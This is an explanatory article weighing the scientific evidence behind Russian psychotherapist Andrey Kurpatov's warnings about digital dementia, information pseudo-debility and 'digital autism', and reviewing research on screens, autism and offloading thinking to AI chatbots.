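# Scientific criticism of Andrey Kurpatov's claims about AI and the brain

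## Who Andrey Kurpatov is and what he claims about screens, AI and the brain

Andrey Kurpatov is a Russian psychotherapist, author and former television host who warns that digital media and artificial intelligence are weakening human thinking. He frames this warning in terms of brain science, and critics accuse him of misusing neuroscience and of promoting pseudoscience (claims presented as science that do not meet its standards of evidence and testing). Whether these charges are fair depends a good deal on the claim. Some of the claims attributed to him are observations any teacher might make, some are about brain networks, and some may not be his.

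Kurpatov is a clinician. Zaitseva (2026), in the Argumenty i Fakty newspaper article *Опыт, который лечит* ("Experience that heals"), introduces him as a *vrach-psikhoterapevt*, a title reserved for physicians in Russia. His books include *Чертоги разума. Убей в себе идиота!* ("Halls of the mind. Kill the idiot in yourself!"; St Petersburg, 2018). He holds posts at the Higher School of Methodology, an educational project, and at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which lists him as Chief Research Officer on the page for its *Neuroscience and human behavior Lab*.

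The bank post gives his words weight, so it helps to know what the laboratory does. Its staff study how people take in information and how customers behave, using EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp), eye trackers, MRI and a device that stimulates the brain through the skull. This is real neuroscience equipment, and the purpose is mostly commercial. As Sber describes the work, the laboratory advises business units, personalises offers to customers, enriches the bank's recommendation and scoring systems, and helps to assess senior managers. None of the products on the bank's list bears on whether phones harm memory. So the title tells us that a large company trusts Kurpatov with research, and it tells us nothing about teenagers' brains. (There is some irony in a critic of digital media running a laboratory that feeds recommendation systems. Irony is not a refutation,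 though.)

In January 2020 Kurpatov presented his warnings at Sberbank's business breakfast in Davos. Three terms often appear alongside his name: digital dementia, information pseudo-debility and digital autism. People often conflate them, although they have separate histories.

### Digital dementia, from South Korea to Russia

Digital dementia is a popular label, not a recognised diagnosis, for mental decline that people blame on heavy use of digital devices. Its best-known proponent is Manfred Spitzer, a German psychiatrist at Ulm, who published *Digitale Demenz* in 2012. The publisher of the Romanian edition, *Demență digitală* (2020), introduces him as the host of a weekly television programme on mind and brain and counts the book among his bestsellers.

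Spitzer credits the discovery to doctors in South Korea. Nechunaev (2018), in *Преодоление клипового мышления у современных студентов* ("Overcoming clip thinking in today's students"), quotes the passage from the Russian translation. According to the passage, Korean doctors in the 2000s saw more and more young adults with poor memory and concentration, scattered attention and blunted emotions, and identified a new disease from these symptoms. Uzlov (2020), in *Психопатология как культурная парадигма* ("Psychopathology as a cultural paradigm"), cites the same book but gives a slightly different account, in which scientists observed the symptoms in 2007 in adolescents, who also had depression and little self-control.

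Doctors who notice more cases of a problem have good reason to run a study, but a popular author's account of what those doctors noticed, retold by other writers with altered details, cannot replace that study.

Nechunaev sets out Spitzer's argument behind the label point by point. According to Spitzer, the brain is like a muscle that grows with exercise and withers without it. Learning changes the connections between nerve cells, and in the hippocampus, a region that handles new memories, newly formed cells survive only if learning uses them. Digital devices do mental work for their users, so the users' brains get less exercise. A driver who always follows satellite navigation never learns to find the way, and someone who keeps everything in the cloud loses the motive to remember it. Spitzer also argues that a child who taps a screen instead of drawing, writing by hand and counting on fingers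 will fall behind intellectually.

Spitzer adds that constantly switching between tasks leads to superficiality, and that the brain regions for social behaviour remain underdeveloped in children whose social life is online. But he says social networks will hardly harm people who learnt their social skills face to face.

These points are not equally strong. It is close to common sense that people who never practise finding routes stay bad at it. It is a much bigger claim that the brain structures involved shrink as a result, and a bigger one still that this shrinkage should be called dementia. In medicine, dementia means losing abilities a person once had, severely enough to disrupt daily life, so the term does not cover a skill someone never learned.

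Uzlov uses the term "digital dementia" even more broadly, for a specific state of the brain in young people who have used gadgets from birth, watch fast-cut video, and struggle to follow by ear anything they have to picture for themselves. He links it to "clip thinking", a Russian expression for thought that is quick, concrete, visual and fragmentary. His article appeared in a neurology journal, but it is an essay in cultural theory that assigns a mental illness to each era: neurosis to modernity and schizophrenia to postmodernity. He gives International Classification of Diseases codes for schizotypal disorder and Asperger syndrome, but not for digital dementia, which has no code.

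### Information pseudo-debility

The label that Russian academic writers tie most directly to Kurpatov is "information pseudo-debility," a supposed condition that resembles mild intellectual disability and is caused by too much information. Russian psychiatrists long used the word *debilnost* for mild intellectual disability, and other people use it as an insult.

Uzlov and Nechunaev disagree about who coined the term. Uzlov credits Kurpatov and cites the 2018 book. Nechunaev credits a professor, A. N. Alekhin, and adds that Kurpatov develops the theme. He cites a page on a question-and-answer website. Neither citation is enough to establish who is right, but the question matters little because both writers treat the idea as one of Kurpatov's.

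More importantly, they disagree about whether it is an ordinary illness. Uzlov calls it a medical term for a mental disorder in which a person who consumes too much information begins to show signs of dementia: a marked lag in development, worse memory, absent-mindedness and weak self-control. Nechunaev also calls it a disease, but distinguishes it from true *debilnost*, a disability that he says comes from abnormal brain development and that treatment does not remove. In the "pseudo" form, he writes, the brain has developed normally, but the person has become dependent on a stream of information and no longer wants to make the effort to think, while holding a high opinion of their own intellect. He says both therapists and teachers can treat this form.

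On Nechunaev's reading, the theory is about habit and motivation and does not depend on brain damage. A psychologist could test it by giving people attention tasks before and after a few weeks away from their phones. Uzlov's reading would require far more evidence. Researchers would have to show that the symptoms form a single syndrome, that information causes them, and that a doctor could distinguish the syndrome from depression or an attention disorder.

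Nechunaev admits the concept is so vague that one could find the disease to some degree in any member of the information civilisation, himself included. A concept that broad cannot serve as a diagnosis, which has to distinguish people who have a disease from people who don't.

### Digital autism, and how it reached a school

Kurpatov uses the term "digital autism" for an inability to maintain long psychological contact with others and a lack of interest in their inner world. The term does not refer to the medical condition autism.

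The British writer Alan Kirby, author of *Digimodernism* (2009), borrowed the word "autism" before Kurpatov did. Uzlov describes Kirby's idea of "pseudo-autism", which holds that the typical personality of early digital culture is detached and closed off, much like Asperger syndrome. Kirby blamed the internet, phones and video games for letting people isolate themselves and make do with text, and popular culture for making sociopathy attractive. The supporting argument, as Uzlov gives it, is that the number of autistic children has grown tenfold or more in ten years. This is weak evidence, since the count also rises when doctors widen their criteria or screen more children. Uzlov does not link Kirby to Kurpatov, and the two could easily have chosen the same metaphor independently.

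Kurpatov's version spread well beyond journals. The website of School No. 21 in Nizhnevartovsk, a city in western Siberia, has an undated, unsigned leaflet for parents, *Цифровой (информационный) аутизм и его последствия* ("Digital (informational) autism and its consequences"). Its subtitle says that virtual life makes people stupid and cruel. The leaflet opens with Kurpatov's definition, giving his name and profession. The next paragraph restates the definition "in simple words" but changes its meaning, saying that digital autism arises when virtual reality matters more to a person than real life. These are different conditions, because someone can be absorbed in an online game every evening and still care a great deal about the inner lives of the other players.

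The author then turns to depression, declining compassion, aggressive commenters, and couples in cafés who each stare at a phone. This discussion includes an account of the brain in which a central network works while we absorb information, a "salience" network switches on when we search for something or find our bearings, and a third state, in which we seem to be thinking of nothing, produces insights. (The third sounds like the default mode network, a set of brain regions more active when a person is not occupied with an outside task.) The author asserts that only one of the three can run at a time, so constant intake of information switches the thinking part of the brain off completely. The leaflet cites no studies for any of this.

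The leaflet attributes only the definition to Kurpatov, not the rest of this passage, although his own theory of thinking also uses the default mode network. The idea of brain systems that take turns was also available elsewhere. Nechunaev gives a version from the neuropsychiatrist Theo Compernolle, in which a "reflecting" brain alternates with an "archiving" one that stores what we learn. A critic would need Kurpatov's own words to show that he got the neuroscience wrong.

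Parents in the same city could also read *Виртуальный аутизм* ("Virtual autism"), a leaflet on a kindergarten's website. It presents the psychologist Marius Zamfir's view that children who spend too long in front of screens develop symptoms identical to those of autism, making the two practically impossible to tell apart. Zamfir is describing clinical symptoms in children, whereas Kurpatov's definition concerns how people treat each other. Kurpatov is not responsible for Zamfir's claim, but by using a clinical word for a social complaint, he made it easy for parents to confuse the two ideas.

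### What would count as evidence

The claims fall into three groups: observations about behaviour, claims about brain mechanisms, and forecasts. The table lists Kurpatov's own definition separately from what others report or add.

| Claim | Who makes it, and when | Kind | What would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot keep up long psychological contact with one another | Kurpatov, as quoted in the school leaflet, undated | Behaviour | The same measures of conversation and friendship, repeated over many years |
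| People take no interest in another person's inner world | Kurpatov, as quoted in the school leaflet, undated | Behaviour | Repeated measures of empathy in comparable groups |
| Dependence on information makes people with normal brains unwilling to think | Nechunaev, 2018, on a theme he says Kurpatov develops | Behaviour, with a cause | Trials that assign some people at random to cut their intake |
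| Too much information worsens memory and self-control and holds back development | Uzlov, 2020, on a term he credits to Kurpatov's 2018 book | Behaviour, presented as a disorder | Studies that follow children for years and allow for other causes |
| Constant intake switches off the thinking part of the brain | The author of the school leaflet, not attributed to Kurpatov | Brain mechanism | Brain imaging during reading, scrolling and rest |

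Kurpatov's claims about behaviour and his claim about brain networks need separate evidence. If teenagers do concentrate less well than their parents did at that age, that would support the claims about behaviour but not the claim about networks, because a person can concentrate badly even when every network is working normally. This distinction matters in much of the dispute over Kurpatov, because a critic can be right about the brain science without showing that teenagers have no trouble concentrating.

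A forecast such as "people will think less" cannot be proved wrong unless it includes a date and a way to measure thinking.

Kurpatov's warning about AI is largely a forecast, and his two labels give it little support. He attributes pseudo-debility to taking in too much information and digital autism to losing touch with other people. A student who has a chatbot write an essay is doing neither. The worry in that case is cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task such as remembering or reasoning to a tool. Spitzer's 2012 complaint about machines that do our mental work fits this worry far better. The claim that AI will make people worse at thinking therefore needs its own evidence, separate from any that supports the claims about social media.

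Russian newspapers have already extended the older term "digital dementia" to cover AI. In *Бот вместо мозга* ("A bot instead of a brain"), published in Argumenty i Fakty in July 2026, Borta (2026) wrote that we use search engines instead of remembering, satnavs instead of maps and sometimes AI instead of thinking, and that people who depend on these tools now have a diagnosis, digital dementia. Doctors do not recognise this diagnosis. The wording is also Borta's, not Kurpatov's. Kurpatov did feature in an article by Zaitseva in the same newspaper two weeks later, but his subject there was changing careers.

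By November the business daily Kommersant was treating the matter as an open dispute. The introduction to its *Мозг на аутсорсинге* (2026) ("The outsourced brain"), an interview with the sociologist Alexander Maksimenko of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, contrasts talk of digital dementia with the view that the brain merely adapts, and that this adaptation is as reversible as the training of a muscle. Spitzer uses the same muscle comparison to alarm people. Maksimenko raises a testable question, whether a person who gave up the smartphone tomorrow would regain the old abilities. The word "dementia" suggests that they would not, while pseudo-debility, at least as Nechunaev explains it, implies that they would.

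## What Russian scientists have said, and what Kurpatov has answered

To weigh an accusation of pseudoscience, a reader needs to know who made it, when, and against which of Kurpatov's statements. A limited search found no text in which Asya Kazantseva, a science journalist, or Alexander Panchin, a biologist who writes against pseudoscience, names Kurpatov. Nor did it turn up any other Russian scientist who criticises him by name, or any reply from him to such a critic. (Egorychev has defended Kurpatov's theory of thinking, but that is not an answer from Kurpatov himself.)

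This doesn't clear Kurpatov, because scientists ignore plenty of bad popular books, and a text search might miss a lecturer who dismissed him in a video. But other people can't check the claim that scientists think he is a pseudoscientist, and he can't answer it, unless a critic quotes one of his sentences and explains what is wrong with it.

### What a charge of pseudoscience has to show

Three Russian academics have written about general tests that a critic could use. None of them names Kurpatov, so they cannot be cited as his critics.

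Bazhanov (2024), in *Как возможны псевдонауки?* ("How are pseudosciences possible?"), defines a pseudoscience as a theory, method or set of recommendations that claims scientific status but only looks like science. Other people cannot reproduce its results, or nobody can verify or falsify its claims, or its supporters adjust their experiments until they get the numbers they want. For Bazhanov, how people arrived at a claim matters most. He sides with the philosophers who rejected Larry Laudan's 1983 argument that words like "pseudoscientific" are empty and only express how we feel about an idea.

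A claim can therefore be wrong and still be scientific. The physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that evolution could have lasted no more than 100 million years, which was far too short. Bazhanov treats this as an honest mistake of the kind scientists make and correct all the time. By the same logic, someone could be right about teenagers and phones without having a scientific basis for the claim.

Bazhanov also sees a wide area between science and pseudoscience. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift was there until geologists accepted it, as was cold fusion before it was rejected. In 2023, 124 researchers signed a letter calling integrated information theory, a prominent theory of consciousness, pseudoscience, mainly because of its experimental failings. Bazhanov thinks the question is still open and that "bad science" or "borderline science" may be a better description. Specialists have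 debated the theory for twenty years and still disagree on what to call it, so calling Kurpatov's claims pseudoscience won't settle much by itself.

Credentials such as Kurpatov's medical training and his post at Sberbank are also poor evidence that his claims are sound. Bazhanov points out that Alexander Butlerov, an outstanding chemist, energetically promoted spiritualism. He also recalls a textbook of "informatiology" that a ministry had recommended and that listed about ten senior academics as reviewers, although he thinks a second-year physics student could have seen that it was pseudoscience.

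Kurpatov's fame is equally poor evidence that his claims are unsound. Filatova's *«Мозговой штурм»* ("Brainstorm", 2017) describes scientists' distrust of colleagues who appear often in the media. The geneticist Neil Hall half-jokingly proposed a "Kardashian index" that compares a researcher's Twitter following with their scientific output. A scientist who scorns a television psychotherapist may have good reasons, but may also just share this distrust.

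The most usable checklist is in Fedorov's *Интеллектуальные уловки постнеклассической психологии* ("Intellectual tricks of post-nonclassical psychology", 2018). He criticizes a movement in Russian academic psychology whose supporters claim to have moved beyond older standards of science, some of them by accepting that there are many truths. He builds on a book by the physicists Alan Sokal and Jean Bricmont, who catalogued misuses of science in postmodern philosophy. The table lists the six tricks he identifies and adds a question, not from his paper, that a critic of Kurpatov could draw from each.

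| Trick | Fedorov's example | A question to ask of Kurpatov |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering self-description | The prefix "post-" implies that the school has overtaken earlier psychology | Does a new label suggest an advance that no discovery supports? |
| Keeping the status of science while refusing its rules | Supporters propose to drop reproducibility as a key requirement | Would he accept a failed replication as evidence against him? |
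| Misusing mathematics and physics | A psychologist describes the collective unconscious with Hilbert spaces, a mathematical tool of quantum physics | Does a brain term refer to something that researchers measured? |
| Indifference to facts | An author says two British thinkers relied on Darwin, though their main works came out four years before his | Do the studies he relies on report what he says they do? |
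| Playing with words | Writers deliberately turn concepts into metaphors | Does "autism" keep the same meaning throughout? |
| Unclear empirical consequences | A study of love announces a new methodology, then uses ordinary psychological tests | What would researchers observe if the theory were false? |

Fedorov thinks the tricks on this list make it harder to build a scientific theory and make the lack of one look acceptable, but he does not offer the list as a definition of pseudoscience. In a later article, *Постнеклассическая психология и псевдонаука* (2020) ("Post-nonclassical psychology and pseudoscience"), he calls the same school fertile ground for pseudoscientific ideas, which is a milder charge than calling it a pseudoscience.

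The question about words bears most obviously on "digital autism". Fedorov accepts that nearly all psychological concepts are metaphors, but he wants psychologists to make them precise. Kurpatov's definition partly does this, since a researcher could measure both of its traits after deciding how long "long" contact is and what counts as interest in another person. The term still uses "autism", a clinical word, as a metaphor.

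Bazhanov draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who argued that once people have a name for a category, they begin to notice cases they used to overlook. A teacher who has just learnt the phrase "digital autism" will probably think they see it in the classroom that week. This would happen whether or not the condition exists, so it is not evidence that it does.

Filatova comes closest to the complaint about misused neuroscience. She explains how to tell good neuroscience from junk, more through cases than rules. In the most famous case, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow and oxygen use in the brain, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. The data showed brain activity. A scan compares a huge number of points, some of which will look active by chance, and the researchers wanted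 to show what happens if nobody corrects for this. Filatova also cites work by Anders Eklund and colleagues, who found that common fMRI software could produce false positives at rates of up to 70%.

Those faults occur in laboratory research, but popular writers more often run into a problem that Filatova calls redundancy. We learn little about beauty or religious experience from knowing that something happens in the brains of ballerinas and Buddhist monks. Similarly, naming a brain network adds nothing to the observation that a teenager who scrolls all evening reads fewer books.

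The name does make the observation more persuasive. Filatova describes an experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues, who found that people judged explanations more convincing when they included neuroscience language. People far from brain science were the most susceptible and neuroscientists the least. Brain scans added to the effect, but Filatova notes that later experiments found the pictures less persuasive, perhaps because people had grown used to them. These findings are a reason to check what support a claim has without the neuroscience language, but they don't show that a writer who talks about the brain is deceiving anyone.

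### Three different charges

People who call Kurpatov's work pseudoscience might mean that he said something false, that he exaggerated a true finding, or that he made a claim no evidence could refute. Each criticism requires different evidence, and he could answer each differently.

False statements are the simplest to deal with. Fedorov's example about Darwin is one, because the publication dates are enough to settle it. A critic of Kurpatov would need his exact words, for instance from the Davos talk, and a reliable source that contradicts them. Kurpatov could then produce a better source or correct himself. One proven error would show only that he had made a mistake, as Kelvin did, while a long run of errors that he refused to correct would be much closer to what Bazhanov has in mind.

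Stretching is harder to identify because it starts from a real finding. Bazhanov warns that scientific ideas can turn into pseudoscience when people apply them in areas they were never meant for. The default mode network exists, for example, but that is far from enough to support the school leaflet's claim about switching off the thinking part of the brain. A fair critic accepts the original finding and identifies the step that the evidence doesn't cover. The right answer is a study that covers that step. Citing the original finding again can sound like an answer without addressing the criticism, which is probably why people keep having the same arguments about popular neuroscience.

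A critic can challenge an unfalsifiable claim without contrary evidence by asking what observation would count against it. Fedorov criticizes the psychologist Viktor Petrenko, who holds that the collective unconscious exists outside space and time. Fedorov asks which measurable quantities it corresponds to and finds no clear answer. Information pseudo-debility, which Nechunaev found too vague to exclude anyone, has a milder form of this problem. Kurpatov could answer the charge by saying in advance what result would make him give the idea up. He could also set a threshold for the condition.

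The first and last of these accusations can't both be true of the same claim. If the claim that people have digital autism is meaningless because nothing could refute it, then research can't have disproved it.

### Scientists who voice similar worries

The subject is respectable enough that a leading Russian journal of neurology and psychiatry published *The problem of digital overload* (Shavlovskaya, 2025), a paper on cognitive impairments in young people. Several senior scientists have also made statements that sound rather like Kurpatov's. None of the three statements below mentions him, and a scientist can share his worry while rejecting his theory, his labels or both.

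Vyacheslav Dubynin, a neurobiologist and professor of physiology at Moscow State University, has come closest to Kurpatov's warning about AI. He told a news agency that people who hand too many complex tasks to AI may become less able to cope with them within a few weeks, RT reported on 1 October in *Нейробиолог Дубынин* (2026) ("Neurobiologist Dubynin"). He thought children, teenagers and young adults were most at risk. Overuse could slow the normal growth of their IQ and emotional intelligence, he said, and weaken their reading, writing, mathematics and ability to spot fakes. He advised people to delegate routine work but keep creative tasks and decisions for themselves.

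This is an expert's opinion, and RT's report cites no study for it. Unlike many warnings, though, it gives a timescale, which makes it easier to test. A researcher could let one group of students give their hard problems to a chatbot for a month, have another group work unaided, and then test both without the chatbot.

Dubynin also suggested that the changes may involve the default mode network, which would need separate evidence. Kurpatov's theory uses this network too, so anyone who called him a pseudoscientist merely for mentioning it would have to say the same of Dubynin.

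Mikhail Didur, who directs the Bekhtereva Institute of the Human Brain in St Petersburg, offers a looser parallel. In December 2025 the institute's parent academy republished his interview with Natalia Leskova (2025), *Мы живём в иллюзорном мире* ("We live in an illusory world"). He said that nature removes whatever is not in demand, and that this applies to the brain too. When Leskova asked whether a brain we don't use begins to lose its intellectual function, he said yes. Spitzer's comparison with a muscle rests on much the same principle.

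But Didur had been explaining that people have moved less since the early twentieth century, and that children now break bones in falls that used to do no harm. He was not talking about screens or AI. He then went straight from qualities that a population loses over generations to abilities that one person loses through disuse. These are different processes, and evidence for one does not support the other.

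Elsewhere in the interview, Didur gives examples of how brain scans can be a poor guide to mental ability. He describes a child with severe intellectual disability whose scans look normal. On the same day, he says, doctors may see a child with hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the skull) whose brain is a strip about a centimetre thick, and who gets good marks at school. Didur admits he cannot explain such cases. He directs a brain institute and can't infer a child's abilities from a scan, so it is hard to see how Kurpatov, a popular author, could infer those of a generation from a theory about networks.

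The psychiatrists Nikolay Neznanov and Aleksandr Kotsyubinsky, with Daniil Kotsyubinsky of the European University at St Petersburg, argue in *Информационная психиатрия* ("Information psychiatry", 2025) that the internet makes people more anxious and neurotic. They do not argue that phones cause dementia. Online information is so plentiful and contradictory, they say, that social norms never have time to settle, and society falls into permanent anomie, the sociologist Émile Durkheim's term for a lack of norms. They add that people online feel watched and interchangeable, however many posts they write.

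The article appeared in the "debating club" section of a psychiatric journal whose editor-in-chief is Neznanov himself. Much of its argument about society relies on Daniil Kotsyubinsky's own book about a "new totalitarianism". It also lists the West's campaign against climate change among the psychologically destructive trends of the internet age. These claims would have to be reworked into a hypothesis before a psychiatrist could test them.

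The opening part of the article is far more careful, and more useful for judging Kurpatov. It lists what psychiatrists do not know. The profession has no agreed way to define or diagnose internet-related disorders, and the main diagnostic manuals offer criteria only for gaming disorder. Researchers have no good instruments for measuring smartphone use, and they don't know whether anxious and depressed teenagers use social media more than their peers do. They have not proved that heavy use of digital technology causes mental illness in children and adolescents. The authors still blame the internet for rising anxiety, with more confidence than these gaps in knowledge justify.

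## Do screens and AI weaken thinking?

The gaps that Neznanov and his co-authors list concern mental illness. Researchers know more about attention, memory and reasoning. Kurpatov's warnings depend on screens causing people to think less well, but most of the hundreds of papers that appear to support him show only that heavy screen users do worse on some test. Far fewer show that screens are the cause.

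### Lasting decline from digital devices

In *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) collected 565 empirical studies as evidence against digital technology, plus another 22 on AI. They state that they looked only for harm, because they wanted to know how bad the effects could be at worst. The number of studies therefore can't be used to judge whether screens do more harm than good.

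Some of the harm is well established. Even a brief interruption from a smartphone makes people worse at sustained attention, and people who use several media at once while studying learn less. But these effects happen while the phone is in use. Showing a lasting decline requires testing the same people at least twice, and about three quarters of the 565 studies tested them only once.

The studies that did follow people over time mostly followed babies and preschoolers, and mostly measured television or total screen time. Some of the results are alarming. In one study, each daily hour of television at ages one and three went with a 9% higher risk of attention problems at seven. However, children whose parents have less education tend both to watch more and to score lower on tests, and this could produce a link even if television did nothing. Statisticians call an outside factor of this kind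 a confounder. When researchers adjust for parents' education and income, as Žnidarič and colleagues report, the apparent harm often shrinks markedly, and in several studies it disappears. One team found no link between daily screen time at three and a half and general cognitive development two years later. Another found that total hours hardly mattered, while having the television on during family meals predicted lower scores. (Video games even came out well in one two-year study, in which they went with larger gains in intelligence.)

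Žnidarič and colleagues don't always write as cautiously as these results require. They describe brain receptors that lose their sensitivity and memory networks that wither from disuse in a way that a reader could easily take for established fact. They do warn that most of the brain evidence is correlational, and that researchers have little direct evidence of progressive change within individuals. But their pages on mechanisms, read on their own, closely resemble Kurpatov's claims.

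One finding in the review is much better explained by distraction than by "dementia". When schools banned mobile phones, pupils' science scores in PISA, an international test of fifteen-year-olds, rose by the equivalent of nearly a year of learning. Pupils with deteriorating brains would not recover because their school banned phones.

The Russian researchers Tretyakova, Pavlova and colleagues (2026) also review the brain evidence in *Факторы современной жизни, негативно влияющие на здоровье нервной системы и когнитивное функционирование* ("Modern life factors that negatively affect nervous system health and cognitive functioning"). They list digital addiction and information overload as threats to the brain, alongside obesity, inactivity, chronic stress and Covid-19. They cite scans in which people addicted to social media had less grey matter in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion.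 In other scans, people who often used several media at once had less dense grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps to control attention.

This is the closest thing to scientific backing for the frightening version of digital dementia, but Tretyakova and colleagues explain why it falls short. Researchers can't always tell whether something in the environment changed the brain or whether people with a certain kind of brain sought it out. If people who struggle to control their impulses are drawn to social media, the scans would look just the same. The same review describes a study that provides much better evidence about exercise. The hippocampus grew by about 2% in older people who took regular aerobic exercise and shrank in a comparison group who only stretched. The scans of social media users have no such comparison. Tretyakova and colleagues also note that heavy gadget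 use often goes with sitting still, so inactivity may cause some of the harm that people blame on the phone.

People who were already adults when personal computers and smartphones arrived are now old enough to be at serious risk of dementia, so studying them is a more direct test. Benge and Scullin (2026), in *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?*, summarise their 2025 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of 57 studies covering 411,430 adults aged 50 and over. Participants were 69 on average at the start, and the studies that tracked people over time lasted 6.2 years on average. People who used computers, smartphones and the internet were less likely to have cognitive impairment or to decline. None of the 57 studies found that using technology raised the risk of dementia.

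Gotkine (2025), in *Digital Technology Linked to Lower Rates of Cognitive Decline*, reported an odds ratio of 0.42 for cognitive impairment. Baylor Magazine's *Technology Use and Reduced Risk for Dementia* (2025), published by Scullin's university, called this a "58% lower risk". That is slightly wrong because the 58% reduction was in the odds, which are the number of people who have a condition divided by the number who don't.

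Suppose that 20 of every 100 older people who don't use digital technology have cognitive impairment. Their odds are 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 0.42 gives the users' odds, 0.105. To turn odds back into a percentage, divide them by one plus themselves: 0.105/1.105 is about 9.5%. So the risk is 20% for non-users and 9.5% for users, which is 52% lower. The answer changes with the starting figure, which in this example is invented:

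| Non-users with impairment | Users with impairment | How much lower the risk is |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2% | 57% |
| 20% | 9.5% | 52% |
| 50% | 29.6% | 41% |

The magazine's figure is nearly right when impairment is rare but far off when it is common. For decline over time, the medical reference service epocrates gives a hazard ratio of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.84). At any given point in the follow-up, the rate at which users began to decline was about three quarters of the rate for non-users.

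None of this proves that smartphones protect the brain. A person in the early stages of dementia may find a phone confusing and give it up, and researchers would then record a non-user with a poor memory. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Benge himself stresses in Scientific American's *Tech Use Isn’t Driving Dementia in Older Adults* that correlation is not causation. The link remained after he and Scullin adjusted for education, income, health and mentally stimulating activities, which makes some other explanations less likely, but such adjustments cannot rule out reverse causation.

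Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, reached a similar result in November. They pooled 25 studies of older adults and found that internet users had 1.49 times the odds of better cognitive function. The individual results varied enormously, and 20 of the 31 studies in their full review measured people only once, so reverse causation is a problem here too. Online entertainment was linked to better cognitive function about as strongly as socialising or practical tasks such as banking, which counts somewhat against the idea that only demanding uses of a device go with a healthy mind.

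A defender of Kurpatov could accept all of this and still fairly reply that the worry is about the young. The older adults in these studies had learnt to find their way, do sums and remember things long before they owned a smartphone, and for many of them the device itself was hard to learn. A child may hand over the same tasks before mastering them. Žnidarič and colleagues say that with AI, adults risk losing skills through disuse, while young people risk never acquiring them. Spitzer's argument about social networks also exempts people like these older adults, so evidence from healthy sixty-nine-year-olds doesn't refute it.

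The claim that digital devices cause lasting cognitive decline is still unsupported. Among older adults, the evidence suggests the opposite, and among children, the link often weakens once researchers account for family factors. Evidence does support the more modest claim that phones distract people who are trying to work or learn.

### Autism-like effects of screens

Zamfir's "virtual autism" and Kurpatov's "digital autism" need separate tests, because only Zamfir is talking about clinical symptoms.

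*Screen Time and Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Ophir, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis relevant to Zamfir's idea. It pooled 46 studies with 562,131 participants and found that more screen time was associated with more autism. The combined log odds ratio was 0.54, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.7, so the odds of autism were roughly 70% higher with more screen time. On its own, this number would reasonably worry a parent.

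The number is probably too high, however. Studies that find a link are easier to publish than studies that find nothing, and a meta-analysis can only include studies that researchers can find. This problem, called publication bias, can be detected because small studies should overestimate and underestimate the true value about equally often. If the published ones mostly err in one direction, some that erred in the other are probably missing. Ophir and colleagues found this kind of imbalance and estimated what the missing studies would have shown. With those estimates included, the log odds ratio fell to 0.22, an odds ratio of about 1.25, and was no longer statistically significant. The corrected figure is itself an estimate, but Ophir and colleagues had also used the largest result whenever a study reported several for the same age group and type of screen, which would also push their first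 figure up.

Reverse causation is especially plausible here. An autistic child may well prefer a tablet to a noisy playground, since using a tablet doesn't require conversation. An earlier review that Ophir and colleagues describe found more screen time among autistic children in 14 of 16 studies, but no data to confirm or refute a causal relationship. Of the 46 studies in the meta-analysis, 41 looked at people at a single point in time, so they can't show whether screen use or autism came first. The five that followed people over time are better evidence and gave a similar result, but autistic traits may affect what a child likes to look at well before diagnosis.

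In *Screen Time Before 2 Years of Age and Risk of Autism*, Lin, Wu and Guo (2024) call the causal relationship elusive. They note that one study of 84,030 children found a link, but studies of other populations did not confirm it, possibly because of unmeasured confounders.

In the meta-analysis, the association was reversed for social media, with autism linked to *less* use. This finding is based on only three results covering 784 people, so it may not hold up. Still, social media is surely close to what most people picture when they hear "digital autism".

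Even a solid link between screen use and autism symptoms would not show that screens cause autism. A child who doesn't respond to their name may be autistic, have poor hearing, or be absorbed in a cartoon. Nearly half of the studies that Ophir and colleagues collected measured symptoms on a scale rather than relying on a diagnosis. Autism is a condition of nervous system development that involves restricted and repetitive behaviour as well as difficulty with communication. Someone could fit Kurpatov's definition without showing any repetitive behaviour.

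The claim that screens cause autism is unsupported. This research did not test Kurpatov's own claim, because it measured something else. Žnidarič and colleagues report a slightly more relevant finding, that over-reliance on chatbots and digital platforms correlates with isolation and reduced empathy. But this correlation could arise because lonely people turn to chatbots for company.

### Handing thinking over to AI

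Chiara Scarampi, a neuroscientist at the University of Geneva, told Scientific American that using reminders or satellite navigation, a form of cognitive offloading, is not inherently harmful and can free the mind for more complex tasks. She also described "digital dementia" as a catchy but overstated idea.

Offloading becomes a problem when the task was meant as practice. A student writes an essay largely to learn how to think something through, whereas a shopper doesn't go to the supermarket to train their memory. A student who uses a chatbot might think less during the task, learn less from it, or gradually lose an ability they already had. Only the loss of an ability is the weakening of the mind that the warnings suggest, but people often cite evidence that students think less during a task as if it proved such a loss.

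In 2025, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information) about their use of generative AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and workers who were more confident in themselves reported more. The researchers asked people about their own effort and did not test their reasoning before and after they used AI, so the survey can't show that anyone's reasoning got worse. Some workers may have sensibly saved effort on dull tasks.

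A study from the MIT Media Lab drew far more attention. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three equal groups, who wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or without tools. Each person stayed in the same group for three sessions while an EEG recorded their brain activity. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the chatbot wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used the chatbot. The study lasted four months.

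The chatbot group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely signals from different parts of the scalp are coupled. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote them accurately. In the fourth session, former chatbot users wrote unaided and still showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues called the build-up of such effects "cognitive debt".

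Weak connectivity during a task is poor evidence of a weaker brain. A driver's heart beats more slowly than a cyclist's, but that doesn't show that driving damages the heart. Only the fourth session bears on lasting effects, and it had just 18 people, whom the researchers split between the two directions of the swap.

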